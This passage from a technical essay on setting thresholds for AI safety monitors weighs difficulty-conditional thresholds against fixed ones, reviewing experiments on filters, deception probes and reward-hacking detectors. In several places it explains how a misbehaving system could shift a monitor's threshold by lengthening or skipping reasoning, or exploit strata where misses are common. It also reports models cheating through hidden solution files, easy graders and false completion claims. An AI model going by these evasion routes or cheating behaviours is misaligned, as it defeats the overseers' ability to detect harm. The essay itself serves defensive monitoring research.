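Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives also applies here. An operator who has to meet an error target on hard tasks has a reason to improve the monitor there. But forcing the monitor to do no better on easy tasks than on hard ones would let more harm through without helping anyone with a hard task. A limit for each stratum avoids this. Gao suggests either capping the highest false-alarm rate in any group or giving each group its own limit. In World A, a 3% limit on hard inputs leads to the compromise thresholds from the previous section, which catch nearly as much harm as the best rule.

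One argument for a single threshold is weaker for monitors than for courts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the community that bears much of the burden of detention also receives much of the benefit. If burdens and benefits are also similar for everyone, the threshold that is best overall is best for each community. A monitor interrupts the user, but the benefit may go to a stranger whom the output would have harmed. The threshold that is best overall can therefore leave users with hard tasks worse off.

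A practical reason to equalize miss rates is that attackers and misbehaving AI systems can move to the tasks where the monitor misses most. This reason doesn't apply in the court example, because defendants can't choose their race to get a more lenient threshold. It favors limiting the highest miss rate in any stratum, even if the monitor then catches less harm on average.

### When the strata are groups of people

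Some kinds of traffic come mostly from particular groups of people. Security researchers, for example, send many of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, so a high false-alarm rate on such requests burdens their profession. But attackers send similar requests, so the base rate of attacks may be higher in this traffic. If it is, the conflict from World A applies, and equal false-alarm rates could let more attacks through. An operator might do better to verify who the researchers are, which gives the monitor evidence beyond the request itself.

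There is usually no reason to think that speakers of one dialect or language make more harmful requests than speakers of another. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.58% of harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English, 23.42 percentage points more than in Standard American English. If base rates are equal across dialects, Chouldechova's identity does not require such a gap.

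The direction of the error also varied between filters. One blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28.29 points more often than those in the standard dialect. Another flagged toxic prompts in African American Vernacular English 18.75 points more often, while a third detected slightly fewer toxic dialect prompts. Making the threshold more lenient for every dialect would reduce false alarms in the first filter but make the third miss even more toxic prompts. The operator has to measure the rates of false alarms and misses for each filter and dialect.

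*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) compares two ways of setting thresholds for detectors of watermarks, the statistical marks that identify AI-generated text. It sets one threshold on unwatermarked text pooled from all languages, as a shared detector would, and a separate threshold for each language, with the same target for false positives. An operator of a safety monitor could make the same comparison with harmless prompts. A large gap between the pooled threshold and a language's own threshold would show that the pooled one gives speakers of that language too many or too few false alarms.

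A more lenient threshold could fix the false-alarm rate but cause too many misses. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) considers systems that handle routine requests automatically and refer uncertain ones to people. A single threshold can lead these systems to refer more requests in some languages than in others, so speakers of those languages get less automation and may wait longer. The system had the right answer for many of the referred requests, but the operator can only know this afterward. The operator therefore has to measure how many errors would get through at the new setting before relaxing the threshold for a language.

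Separate thresholds also require the monitor to infer a user's dialect or language. A language written in its own script is easy to identify, but inferring a dialect may amount to guessing the user's ethnicity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that American constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, while some employment and housing laws prohibit unjustified disparities even when nobody intended them. Those laws may not cover a particular monitor, but people could raise similar objections whether the operator uses separate thresholds or leaves the disparity in place.

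Improving the score can make this choice unnecessary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a classifier for harmful text in many languages, using multilingual data designed to prevent a non-Latin script alone from raising a prompt's score. If this works, the operator can apply one threshold without first identifying the user's language.

All of these comparisons depend on accurate labels. COMPAS was meant to predict new crimes, but the data recorded arrests, and Long notes that biased policing can make the gap between the two vary by race. A monitor's labels could have a similar flaw if reviewers mistake harmless slang for a threat or overlook subtle sabotage in difficult code. The measured error rates could then be equal across groups even if the true rates differed.

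## What experiments with conditional thresholds have found

A conditional threshold has to equalize whichever error rate the operator chooses on real data, with imperfect scores and limited labels. The most detailed experiments concern factual errors in language models' answers. There are fewer tests on harmful or deceptive behavior, and their results are less encouraging.

### Filtering false claims by topic

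Rubashevskii and colleagues had language models write 300 long answers on each of eight topics, including inventions, landmarks and films. They split each answer into single claims, and GPT-4o labelled each claim true or false. A filter then removed every claim whose uncertainty score was above a threshold. They aimed for 80% of the filtered answers to contain no false claims.

With one threshold for all topics, the answers from the model Mistral 7B met this target on average, but about 86% of the answers about inventions were free of false claims, compared with 73% of those about landmarks. An adaptive threshold, which used the predicted quantiles described earlier, brought these figures to 81% and 79%. It was based on the text of the prompt and didn't require the topic as an input.

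The table shows how far the eight topics were from the 80% target on average, in percentage points.

| Threshold | Mistral 7B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Adaptive, from the prompt's text | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Separate for each known topic | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Method of Cherian and colleagues, with known topics | 1.63 | 2.12 |

Simply setting a separate threshold for each group worked best, so an operator who already knows the relevant groups may not need anything more complex. The adaptive method is more useful when the groups are unknown. It also beat the fixed threshold in all 18 variations that Rubashevskii and colleagues tried, such as different ways of summarizing the prompt. In another test, on multiple-choice questions from 16 subjects, it was usually closer to the target than the fixed threshold was.

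These averages make the adaptive method look more dependable than it would be for one operator. Rubashevskii and colleagues averaged each topic's results over 100 random splits of the data before measuring the distance from the 80% target, but an operator calibrates only once. Across splits, the standard deviation of a topic's result was about 5.7 points with the adaptive threshold and 3.7 with the fixed one. If the results follow a bell curve, a topic's result in a single split of Mistral's answers would typically miss the target by about 4.5 points with either method. For Gemma, it would typically miss by about 7 points with the fixed threshold and 5 with the adaptive one.

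Some of this variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per topic, which affects both methods. But the adaptive method also has less data for calibration, because it uses 30% of the answers to train the model that predicts quantiles. The fixed threshold can use those answers for calibration.

The adaptive threshold removed fewer claims about inventions and more about landmarks, but it barely changed how much the filter removed overall. Mistral's answers kept an average of 3.73 claims instead of 3.66. Both methods removed about 82% of the true claims. The uncertainty score was weak, and adjusting the threshold by topic didn't make it better at separating true claims from false ones. A safety monitor with a similarly weak score could have equal error rates across categories and still be unusable.

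### Keeping correct answers to hard problems

Ye and colleagues tested their filtering rule, described earlier, which aims to keep at least one correct candidate answer for a chosen share of prompts. The model Llama 3 8B generated five answers to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average verifier score of its five answers, with worse scores meaning a harder problem, and divided the problems into five equal groups from easiest to hardest.

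The table gives the results for a 95% target. The "worst group" is the one where the system kept a correct answer least often.

| Rule | Correct answer kept, all problems | Correct answer kept, worst group | Answers kept per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Conditional threshold | 95.0% | 88.9% | 4.08 |
| Conditional threshold, shortened list | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
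| Best-scoring answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The conditional threshold clearly helped the worst group. On its own, it reduced the number of answers only from 4.73 to 4.08. Ye and colleagues then reduced the number to 2.35 by dropping any accepted answer that the model had produced after the best-scoring one.

Keeping only the best-scoring answer was about as reliable in the worst group and much more selective. This method compares answers only with other answers to the same problem, so a problem that lowers all their scores doesn't affect the choice. A monitor could also compare an output with other outputs for the same input, but it couldn't just accept the least suspicious one, because all of them might be harmful.

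The fixed threshold did much worse at less demanding targets. With an 80% target, it kept a correct answer for only 18% of the problems in the worst group, compared with 72% for the conditional threshold. It still met the target on average because it almost always kept a correct answer to the easier problems. This is the clearest real example here of a marginal guarantee holding while the threshold fails on hard inputs.

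The results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were weaker. With an 80% target, the conditional threshold with the shortened list kept a correct answer for only 76.2% of questions, and the figure for the worst group rose only from 65.1% to 65.4%. Without the shortening, the overall figure was 79.6% and the worst group reached 76.3%, but the system kept 1.69 answers per question instead of 1.43. Ye and colleagues proved that conditional thresholds can keep fewer answers under certain assumptions about the scores, but those assumptions probably don't hold here.

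With a 70% target, the conditional threshold raised the worst group from 49.3% to 62.8% with the shortened list, and to 68.9% without it. The average number of answers kept per question fell from 0.90 to 0.88 with the shortened list and rose to 0.97 without it. These averages are below one because the system sometimes kept no answer.

Ye and colleagues also tested captions for photographs from the Flickr8k collection. With a 97% target, the conditional threshold without shortening raised the worst group's result from 85.2% to 94.6% and reduced the captions kept per photograph from 1.84 to 1.25. Keeping only the best caption did nearly as well again, at 93.2%.

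These tests give the conditional threshold an advantage because Ye and colleagues used the same measure of difficulty to set the threshold and to form the groups on which they judged it. The results don't show whether the threshold would also help on problems that are hard by some other measure.

### Why hard inputs get looser limits in one case and stricter limits in another

Ye and colleagues' thresholds are more lenient on hard prompts, but in other experiments the filter is stricter on difficult topics. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then removed claims so that each biography would have a chosen probability of containing at most three false ones. With a fixed threshold, how often biographies exceeded that limit depended on how often people viewed the person's page. The conditional threshold evened out these rates by keeping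 more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, about whom the model was less certain.

The difference arises because the two experiments limit different errors. Discarding an answer or a claim corresponds to raising an alarm. Ye and colleagues limit the chance of discarding every correct answer, which is similar to a false-alarm rate. Correct answers to hard prompts tend to get worse scores, so the threshold has to be looser for those prompts. Cherian and colleagues limit the chance of letting too many false claims through, which is similar to a miss rate. Their filter therefore has to be stricter where false claims are common or hard to spot.

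An operator therefore can't take the direction of the adjustment from these experiments without first choosing an error rate to equalize.

### How much this says about harmful behavior

The experiments on factual errors are good evidence that conditional thresholds can even out error rates between groups. The method should also even out false alarm rates, because it needs only labelled harmless cases and features that predict their scores. The experiments are much weaker evidence that conditional thresholds would help a monitor catch more harm.

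About 19% of the claims in Mistral's answers were false, so Rubashevskii and colleagues had plenty of examples to work with. An operator looking for sabotage may have almost no examples of it, and therefore can't equalize miss rates in the same way.

The topic experiment also had a looser target, allowing 20% of answers to contain a false claim, while a monitor might have a false-alarm limit of 1%. If a stratum has 300 harmless cases, about 60 are above the threshold at the 20% level, but only three are above it at 1%. With so few cases to set the threshold, a method that works at 20% may be too erratic at 1%.

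A deceptive system might choose mistakes that the filter is likely to miss. None of the experiments on factual errors tested this, since their models' mistakes weren't selected to evade the filter.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao examined monitors closer to those used for safety, in four settings. The figures below are for monitors that combined a model's activations with the visible text. Gao set each threshold to keep false alarms to at most 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence.

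| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% limit | Detection rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with high stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Requests that a model would refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Agents following injected instructions (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| Agents failing tasks in a web browser | 0.871 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor achieved it. The 58% on AgentDojo is also misleading, because 20% of the harmless cases triggered an alarm although the limit was 10%. The browser tasks had too few harmless calibration cases to set a threshold.

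The low detection rates had several causes, and different thresholds would help with only some of them. For high-stakes requests, Gao had just 69 harmless calibration cases, which led to a very cautious threshold. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the actual rate was 0.7%, so more data might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more of these requests. For refusals, there were 372 cases, but even a threshold without the extra caution caught only about 75% at the 5% setting, mainly because the scores of the two kinds of request overlapped.

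Gao did not test conditional thresholds, because some groups of tasks had too few harmful and harmless cases. The closest evidence comes from the text-based monitor on AgentDojo, whose two false alarms were both on Slack tasks. Its 14.3% false-alarm rate there comes from only 14 harmless cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 43%.

The monitor's only two correct detections at that setting were also in Slack, so a higher threshold for Slack might have removed the false alarms but might also have removed both detections.

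Two of Gao's settings also have little to do with misbehavior, because a high-stakes request may be innocent and developers often want a model to refuse. AgentDojo, the setting most like monitoring for harmful actions, had the lowest detection rate at the 5% limit.

### Direct tests on safety classifiers

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested a toxic-comment classifier with separate thresholds for groups of comments that mentioned a particular identity, such as white, Muslim or female. For each group, Surana looked for the threshold that brought the error rate closest to that on comments mentioning no identity.

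The thresholds made little difference on new comments. The gap in error rates fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments mentioning white people, from 5.1 to 4.7 for men and from 3.8 to 3.0 for Christians. It grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women.

Surana attributes this to the classifier giving a few harmless comments very high scores, so that no threshold can separate them from toxic ones. That explanation is doubtful for the version used in the test, which scored only 0.5% of the harmless comments mentioning white people above 0.9. The groups were also small. Only 247 test comments mentioned Muslims, so the increase in that gap amounts to about five comments.

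Surana tried to equalize the total error rate, which combines false alarms and misses, but that may have been impossible anyway. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 over all comments but 0.76 among those mentioning white people, and changing a threshold can't improve the ranking within a group. Separate thresholds might still have equalized the false-alarm rates, which would have been a fairer test of the method.

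Referring uncertain comments to people also did not help equally for all groups. When Surana kept only the most confident 70% of classifications, the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%. The gap for comments mentioning white people was still 11 points, because the classifier was often confident when it misclassified them. An operator who sends only middle-range scores to a stronger monitor could have the same problem.

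*Poly-Guard* (2025) provides further evidence that false alarms vary by subject, although it doesn't test separate thresholds. In one set of legal prompts, Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate ranged from 60% to 100% across six risk categories, and Bedrock Guardrail's ranged from 0% to 60%. The rates differ in such large steps that some categories probably contain only five or ten cases. Llama Guard 2 flagged every harmless prompt in the set, so its overall threshold or its score needs fixing before anyone adjusts the threshold by category.

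A threshold can also suit some data sets better than others. The classifier Qwen3Guard ranked cases best on average in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but a competitor made better decisions on two collections of prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* attributes such results to brittle thresholds. If that is right, setting a separate threshold for each source of traffic might recover some of the lost performance.

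### Thresholds that vary for other reasons

Content moderators already vary thresholds, but usually not by difficulty. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes a method for choosing a threshold for each of several classification tasks, which together determine whether content breaks a platform's rules. The method caught more violations while keeping precision high. *FlexGuard* (2026) gives content a risk score from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies.

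Thresholds can vary by reader. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) fitted a personal threshold to each participant's judgments of what was toxic. The personal threshold was more accurate than the best single classifier for 71.5% of participants.

These results only weakly support difficulty-dependent thresholds. A stricter policy or a more sensitive reader changes what counts as harmful, so the threshold changes too. Adjusting for difficulty keeps the definition of harm the same and tries to correct for how the score behaves on hard inputs. This is harder because the operator has to work out how much of a high score is due to difficulty.

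### Deception and reward hacking

Research on deception probes has mostly compared scores while applying the same false-alarm limit to all traffic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared several monitors at a 1% false-alarm rate. On agents built with a large Qwen3.5 model, the share of steps flagged after misbehavior began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Choosing a better score therefore improved detection substantially without any adjustment for context.

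Whether a threshold is set from token scores or response scores can matter as much. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce an earlier deception probe, whose published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When the researchers instead calculated one score per response and allowed false alarms on 1% of responses, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. A comparison between fixed and conditional thresholds would mean little if one were set from token scores and the other from response scores.

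In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) come closest to testing context on misbehaving agents. They studied reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. Their agents played a text-based household game with extra actions that let them cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A probe measured signs of reward hacking in the agents' activations.

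Wilhelm and Kao then trained a simple model to predict whether the next action would be bad. It combined the probe's score with the agent's uncertainty and with context, such as the previous action and whether the game offered a way to cheat. They flagged the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk. This is a version of correcting the score and keeping one threshold.

When flagging a fifth of steps, the combined model caught 30.6% of bad actions, while the probe alone caught 19.7%, no better than the 20% expected from flagging at random. The improvement was substantial, because about 53% of steps led to a bad action and even a perfect monitor could have caught only about 38% of them. Some of the improvement came from the agent's uncertainty; flagging steps by uncertainty alone caught 25.7%.

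But many of these actions were merely invalid or unhelpful. For explicit cheating, which is closer to what a safety monitor should catch, the detection rate fell from 67.9% to 60.3% when Wilhelm and Kao added the other information. Context should have especially helped here, since an agent can choose an easy grader only when the game offers one. But there were only 184 examples of cheating, so the difference is about 14 detections. The model may also have had too few examples to learn how context mattered.

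## What difficulty means and whether a monitor can measure it

An operator who wants a threshold to depend on difficulty has to measure difficulty first. The experiments in the previous section used several proxies, such as a prompt's topic or a verifier's average score for a set of answers. These proxies don't all measure the same thing, and misbehavior by the monitored system can change some of them.

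### Difficulty for people, for the model and for the monitor

Exam designers use item response theory to measure how hard questions are for people. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A student whose ability matches the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a student whose ability is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. The test-takers can also be AI systems. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the theory to coding agents and predicts difficulty from features of each task, so it can also estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent has tried.

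*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's difficulty for a particular model by the expected success rate, the probability that a single answer from the model is correct. The paper estimates this rate from repeated attempts, and the estimate is rough if there are few. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five attempts and about 7 with 50.

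Difficulty for the monitor is the overlap between the scores it gives to harmless and harmful outputs. If the overlap is large, no threshold separates the two well.

The same problem can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another. Most students may fail a competition problem that a strong model solves nearly every time, and the model's rare wrong solutions may be very hard for a monitor to recognize. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and difficulties estimated from 35 models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

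How hard a task is for a model and how hard the model's work is for a monitor to check can even move in opposite directions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B check other models' solutions. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' mistakes were often obvious, such as self-contradictions, while the stronger models tended to build a consistent argument on an early error.

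Problems that are harder to solve aren't always harder to monitor. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested a probe on three models' solutions to MATH problems. The share of wrong solutions ranged from 3.7% to 74.8% depending on the model and the difficulty level, but the probe's AUROC hardly changed. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), however, the weak verifier left more cases unclear on the hardest level. At that level, a system that sent only unclear cases to a strong verifier reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, while sending every case reached 63.5% with 2.8.

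To set a threshold, the operator needs to know how difficult inputs are for the monitor, but the overlap between harmless and harmful scores isn't enough. In World B, difficulty raises every score by one point, so easy and hard inputs have the same overlap but their best thresholds are one point apart. The operator has to know how high harmless outputs score on each kind of input. To correct the score, the operator also needs to know how high harmful outputs score and how common they are. Difficulty for people or for the model is useful only for predicting these things.

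### Predicting difficulty before the model answers

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal how hard a problem is before the model writes anything. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. One data set contained problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with difficulties estimated from students' results, so they could compare how hard the same problems were for humans and for the model. They trained the probes on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975.

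The table shows rank correlations between predicted and measured difficulty for the model GPT-OSS-20B at three settings for how long it reasons.

| Prediction | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model difficulty, from activations | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model difficulty, from the words in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted which problems are hard for students much better than which are hard for the model, and the gap grew as the model reasoned for longer. Some of the decline in predicting what is hard for the model may come from noisy labels, because Lugoloobi and colleagues made only five attempts per problem with this model. If it solves most problems every time, there is also little variation to predict.

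Predicting plain success or failure gave similar results. On three other mathematics benchmarks, where the most common of five answers counted as the model's answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high setting, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92%. A small neural network recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76 at the high setting.

The correlation between how hard problems are for students and how hard the probe predicted they would be for the model also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45, as reasoning increased. The model still wrote more on problems that students find hard, including ones it could solve reliably. Human ratings are therefore likely to predict a model's failures less well as models improve.

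An operator without access to activations has other options, but they have limits:

- *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts coding agents' success from features of the task. Some of these describe the reference solution, which a live monitor doesn't have.
- Another model's activations may be enough in mathematics. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) finds that they predict a model's correctness there about as well as its own do, even on problems that only one of the two models solves.
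- Asking a language model how hard a question is for people works poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), the models' estimates agreed more with each other than with students' actual results.

Errors in predicting difficulty make conditional thresholds less effective. Suppose a predictor in the running example recognizes 70% of hard inputs and mistakes 5% of easy inputs for hard ones. Calibrating each predicted group separately to a 1% false-alarm rate gives thresholds of about 2.43 for inputs predicted to be easy and 3.15 for those predicted to be hard. But the false-alarm rate on all hard inputs is about 3.4%, because 30% of them get the lower threshold meant for easy inputs. That rate is below the 5.6% under the fixed threshold but well above 1%.

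### How much the choice of features matters

Ye and colleagues compared three feature sets on TriviaQA, aiming to keep a correct answer for 70% of questions. The table shows how often the system kept a correct answer in the worst group.

| Threshold depends on | Shortened list | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the sampled answers | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| The verifier's worst score for any sampled answer | 56.5% | 57.4% |
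| Whether either measure is unusually high | 62.8% | 69.2% |

The fixed threshold, which ignored difficulty, achieved 49.3%. With the shortened list, a threshold that depended only on disagreement therefore did worse than the fixed threshold for the worst group. This was partly because the list was shortened, since the disagreement-based threshold beat the fixed one when the system kept the full list.

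The comparison is biased toward the combined feature because that feature also defines the groups, but it still shows that a plausible measure of difficulty may bring little benefit. All three sets of features require sampled answers, so the monitored model's behavior can influence them.

### Detecting hard questions instead of bad answers

A detector can rank outputs well even if its scores depend only on the question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each, where a higher score means an answer is more likely to be correct. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

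Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two components. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If λ is the share of these pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same question, so λ is 0.18. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9. When a benchmark has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled figure does not directly test whether the detector can tell good answers from bad ones.

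Real detectors can have this problem. Bulut used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 was correct, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that reads activations after the first four tokens of an answer. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts.

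Activations can still sometimes reveal whether an attempt has succeeded. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They had each model attempt programming problems several times and kept only problems with both passing and failing attempts. A probe then ranked attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't improve its score. Its peak within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. The probe could also distinguish working programs from versions with small errors, such as a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to", with an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69.

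The probe offered little beyond the model's own confidence. In a follow-up with the model DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the best confidence measure scored 0.838. These figures come from only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues used the same data to choose the best layer for the probe, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a probe can still rely on other shortcuts. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of pairs. But correct answers usually took longer to state their conclusion. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the incorrect answer stated its conclusion sooner, and in 52% of the rest.

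Conditional thresholds remove the part of a monitor's score that reflects difficulty. If the score measures nothing else, a monitor that holds false alarms to 5% at every level of difficulty will catch only 5% of harmful outputs. A fixed threshold may catch more by flagging hard tasks, if harm is more common on them, but a reviewer can't use it to tell which attempt at a task was harmful. Developers can check whether a score measures anything besides difficulty by running the same task many times, but they need tasks on which the system misbehaves only sometimes.

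### Three ways difficulty can be related to harm

Suppose first that difficulty raises only the scores of harmless outputs. In the running example, let harmful outputs have an average score of 3 on all inputs, and let harm be equally common on easy and hard inputs, so that 90 of the 100 harmful outputs are on easy inputs. The fixed threshold catches about 66 of the 100. Separate thresholds that equalize false-alarm rates catch about 71 with the same number of false alarms, which is almost exactly the best possible result. Conditioning on difficulty helps here because it removes noise from the scores.

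Some monitors do seem to react to difficulty in this way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers wrongly rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves for comparison and made mistakes, which appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. But only the pattern of scores fits this case, because the errors these verifiers looked for are by definition more common on hard problems.

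If difficulty also makes harm more likely, setting separate thresholds for easy and hard inputs can discard useful evidence. In World A, which has the same scores but half of the harmful outputs on hard inputs, the separate thresholds caught 56 harmful outputs and the fixed threshold caught 66. The two rules do equally well when about 24% of harmful outputs are on hard inputs, which means harm is a little under three times as common there as on easy inputs. To choose between the rules, an operator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common harm is on hard inputs relative to easy ones.

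Tests of reward hacking suggest that base rates often rise with difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models text-based puzzles with planted ways to cheat, including a hidden file that contained the solution. They made the puzzles harder by, for example, allowing fewer guesses or adding disks to move. Most models cheated more often as difficulty rose, although there were only ten runs for each combination of model, puzzle and level. In *SpecBench* (2026), the most severe reward hacking by coding agents also increased with the size of the program they had to write, but only loosely.

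Models may cheat less on harder tasks when cheating itself takes skill. Models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) that had learned to cheat did so less often on a harder programming benchmark, apparently because it was harder to cheat successfully. An operator therefore can't assume, without checking, that hard tasks have a higher base rate of cheating.

The remaining possibility is that misbehavior changes the measure of difficulty. A monitor could use length of reasoning as the measure, since models tend to write more on problems that people find hard, but a system that plans sabotage may also reason for longer. If the monitor treats the longer reasoning as a sign of a hard task and raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33, its chance of catching a harmful output with an average score of 3 falls from 75% to 37%. A radar target can mask itself in a similar way if its own echo leaks into the cells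 that set the threshold.

Misbehavior can also make reasoning shorter. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with loopholes, and one small model learned to skip its reasoning entirely. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are dishonest, and half of the dishonest outputs and 1% of the honest ones contain no reasoning. A monitor that flags every output without reasoning catches 50 dishonest outputs and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose the operator sets separate thresholds for outputs with and without reasoning, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and nothing else distinguishes honest outputs from dishonest ones. The monitor raises the same number of false alarms but catches only about one dishonest output, because it compares outputs without reasoning only with each other.

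The length of reasoning isn't always informative, though. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, it changed similarly in cheating and honest models. They got much better results by cutting the reasoning short at several points and checking how early the model could give an answer that earned the reward. Cheating models could usually do so earlier. This measure of effort is good evidence of cheating, so a monitor should use it in the score rather than to adjust the threshold.

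### Conditioning on what is fixed before the output

These cases suggest that, as a rule of thumb, the threshold should depend only on features fixed before the monitored system starts its output. The system can't change these features by misbehaving, so producing a harmful output can't make the threshold more lenient. Within a stratum, harmful and harmless outputs then come from inputs of the same kind. The wording of the task, the tools available and the size of the code base are all fixed in advance, although a user may still disguise a request.

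A verifier's average score for several answers doesn't qualify, because a model that misbehaves in most of them would make the average more suspicious and the threshold more lenient. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes meet the rule on timing, but they read the activations of the monitored system, which might already reflect a plan to misbehave. An estimate from a separate model avoids that risk.

Base rates are still needed under the rule. Whether a task offers a way to cheat is fixed in advance, but it affects how likely cheating is. Using the same false-alarm rate for tasks with and without a way to cheat would waste alarms on tasks where the agent can't cheat.

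The rule can also be too strict. Suppose a server fails halfway through a task, and an honest agent repeatedly retries its commands and looks for workarounds. The failure happens after the agent starts, so under the rule the monitor couldn't take it into account. But if the agent didn't cause the failure, it is reasonable to compare its behavior with that of honest agents during other failures, and doing so would prevent false alarms. The rule should exclude features that misbehavior can affect, and timing is only a convenient way to check for that. The operator should therefore confirm the failure from the server's own logs, because an agent could crash the server itself or report a failure that never happened.

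## How much calibration data conditional thresholds need

Even with a reliable measure of difficulty, an operator needs labelled harmless cases at each difficulty level. Using more levels tracks difficulty more closely but leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold. No amount of data is enough if the operator wants a guarantee for every input.

### Why a guarantee for every input is impossible

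Vovk proved this for prediction sets, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and the argument carries over to alarms. Suppose an operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on every input, without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. Let s be any score, however high, and suppose that on some group of inputs the monitor would flag an output scoring s with probability 2%, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If inputs hardly ever repeat, we can shrink this group until the calibration set almost certainly contains no inputs from it.

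If the distribution changes so that every harmless output on these inputs scores exactly s, the calibration set almost certainly stays the same, and so does the monitor. But the monitor now raises false alarms on these inputs about 2% of the time, which breaks the guarantee. A monitor that keeps the guarantee can therefore flag a score of s at most 1% of the time on almost every input. This applies to every score, including those of harmful outputs, so the monitor catches at most 1% of them. The operator could do as well by flagging 1% of outputs at random.

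Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur, because the operator can calibrate on earlier cases of the same input. A job that runs the same prompt every night might qualify, but most prompts are too rare. A prompt that makes up a millionth of harmless traffic is missing from 99.9% of calibration sets of 1,000 cases, so the monitor could catch at most about 1.1% of harmful outputs on it. The operator also can't avoid the problem by first estimating a typical harmless score for each input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and the median.

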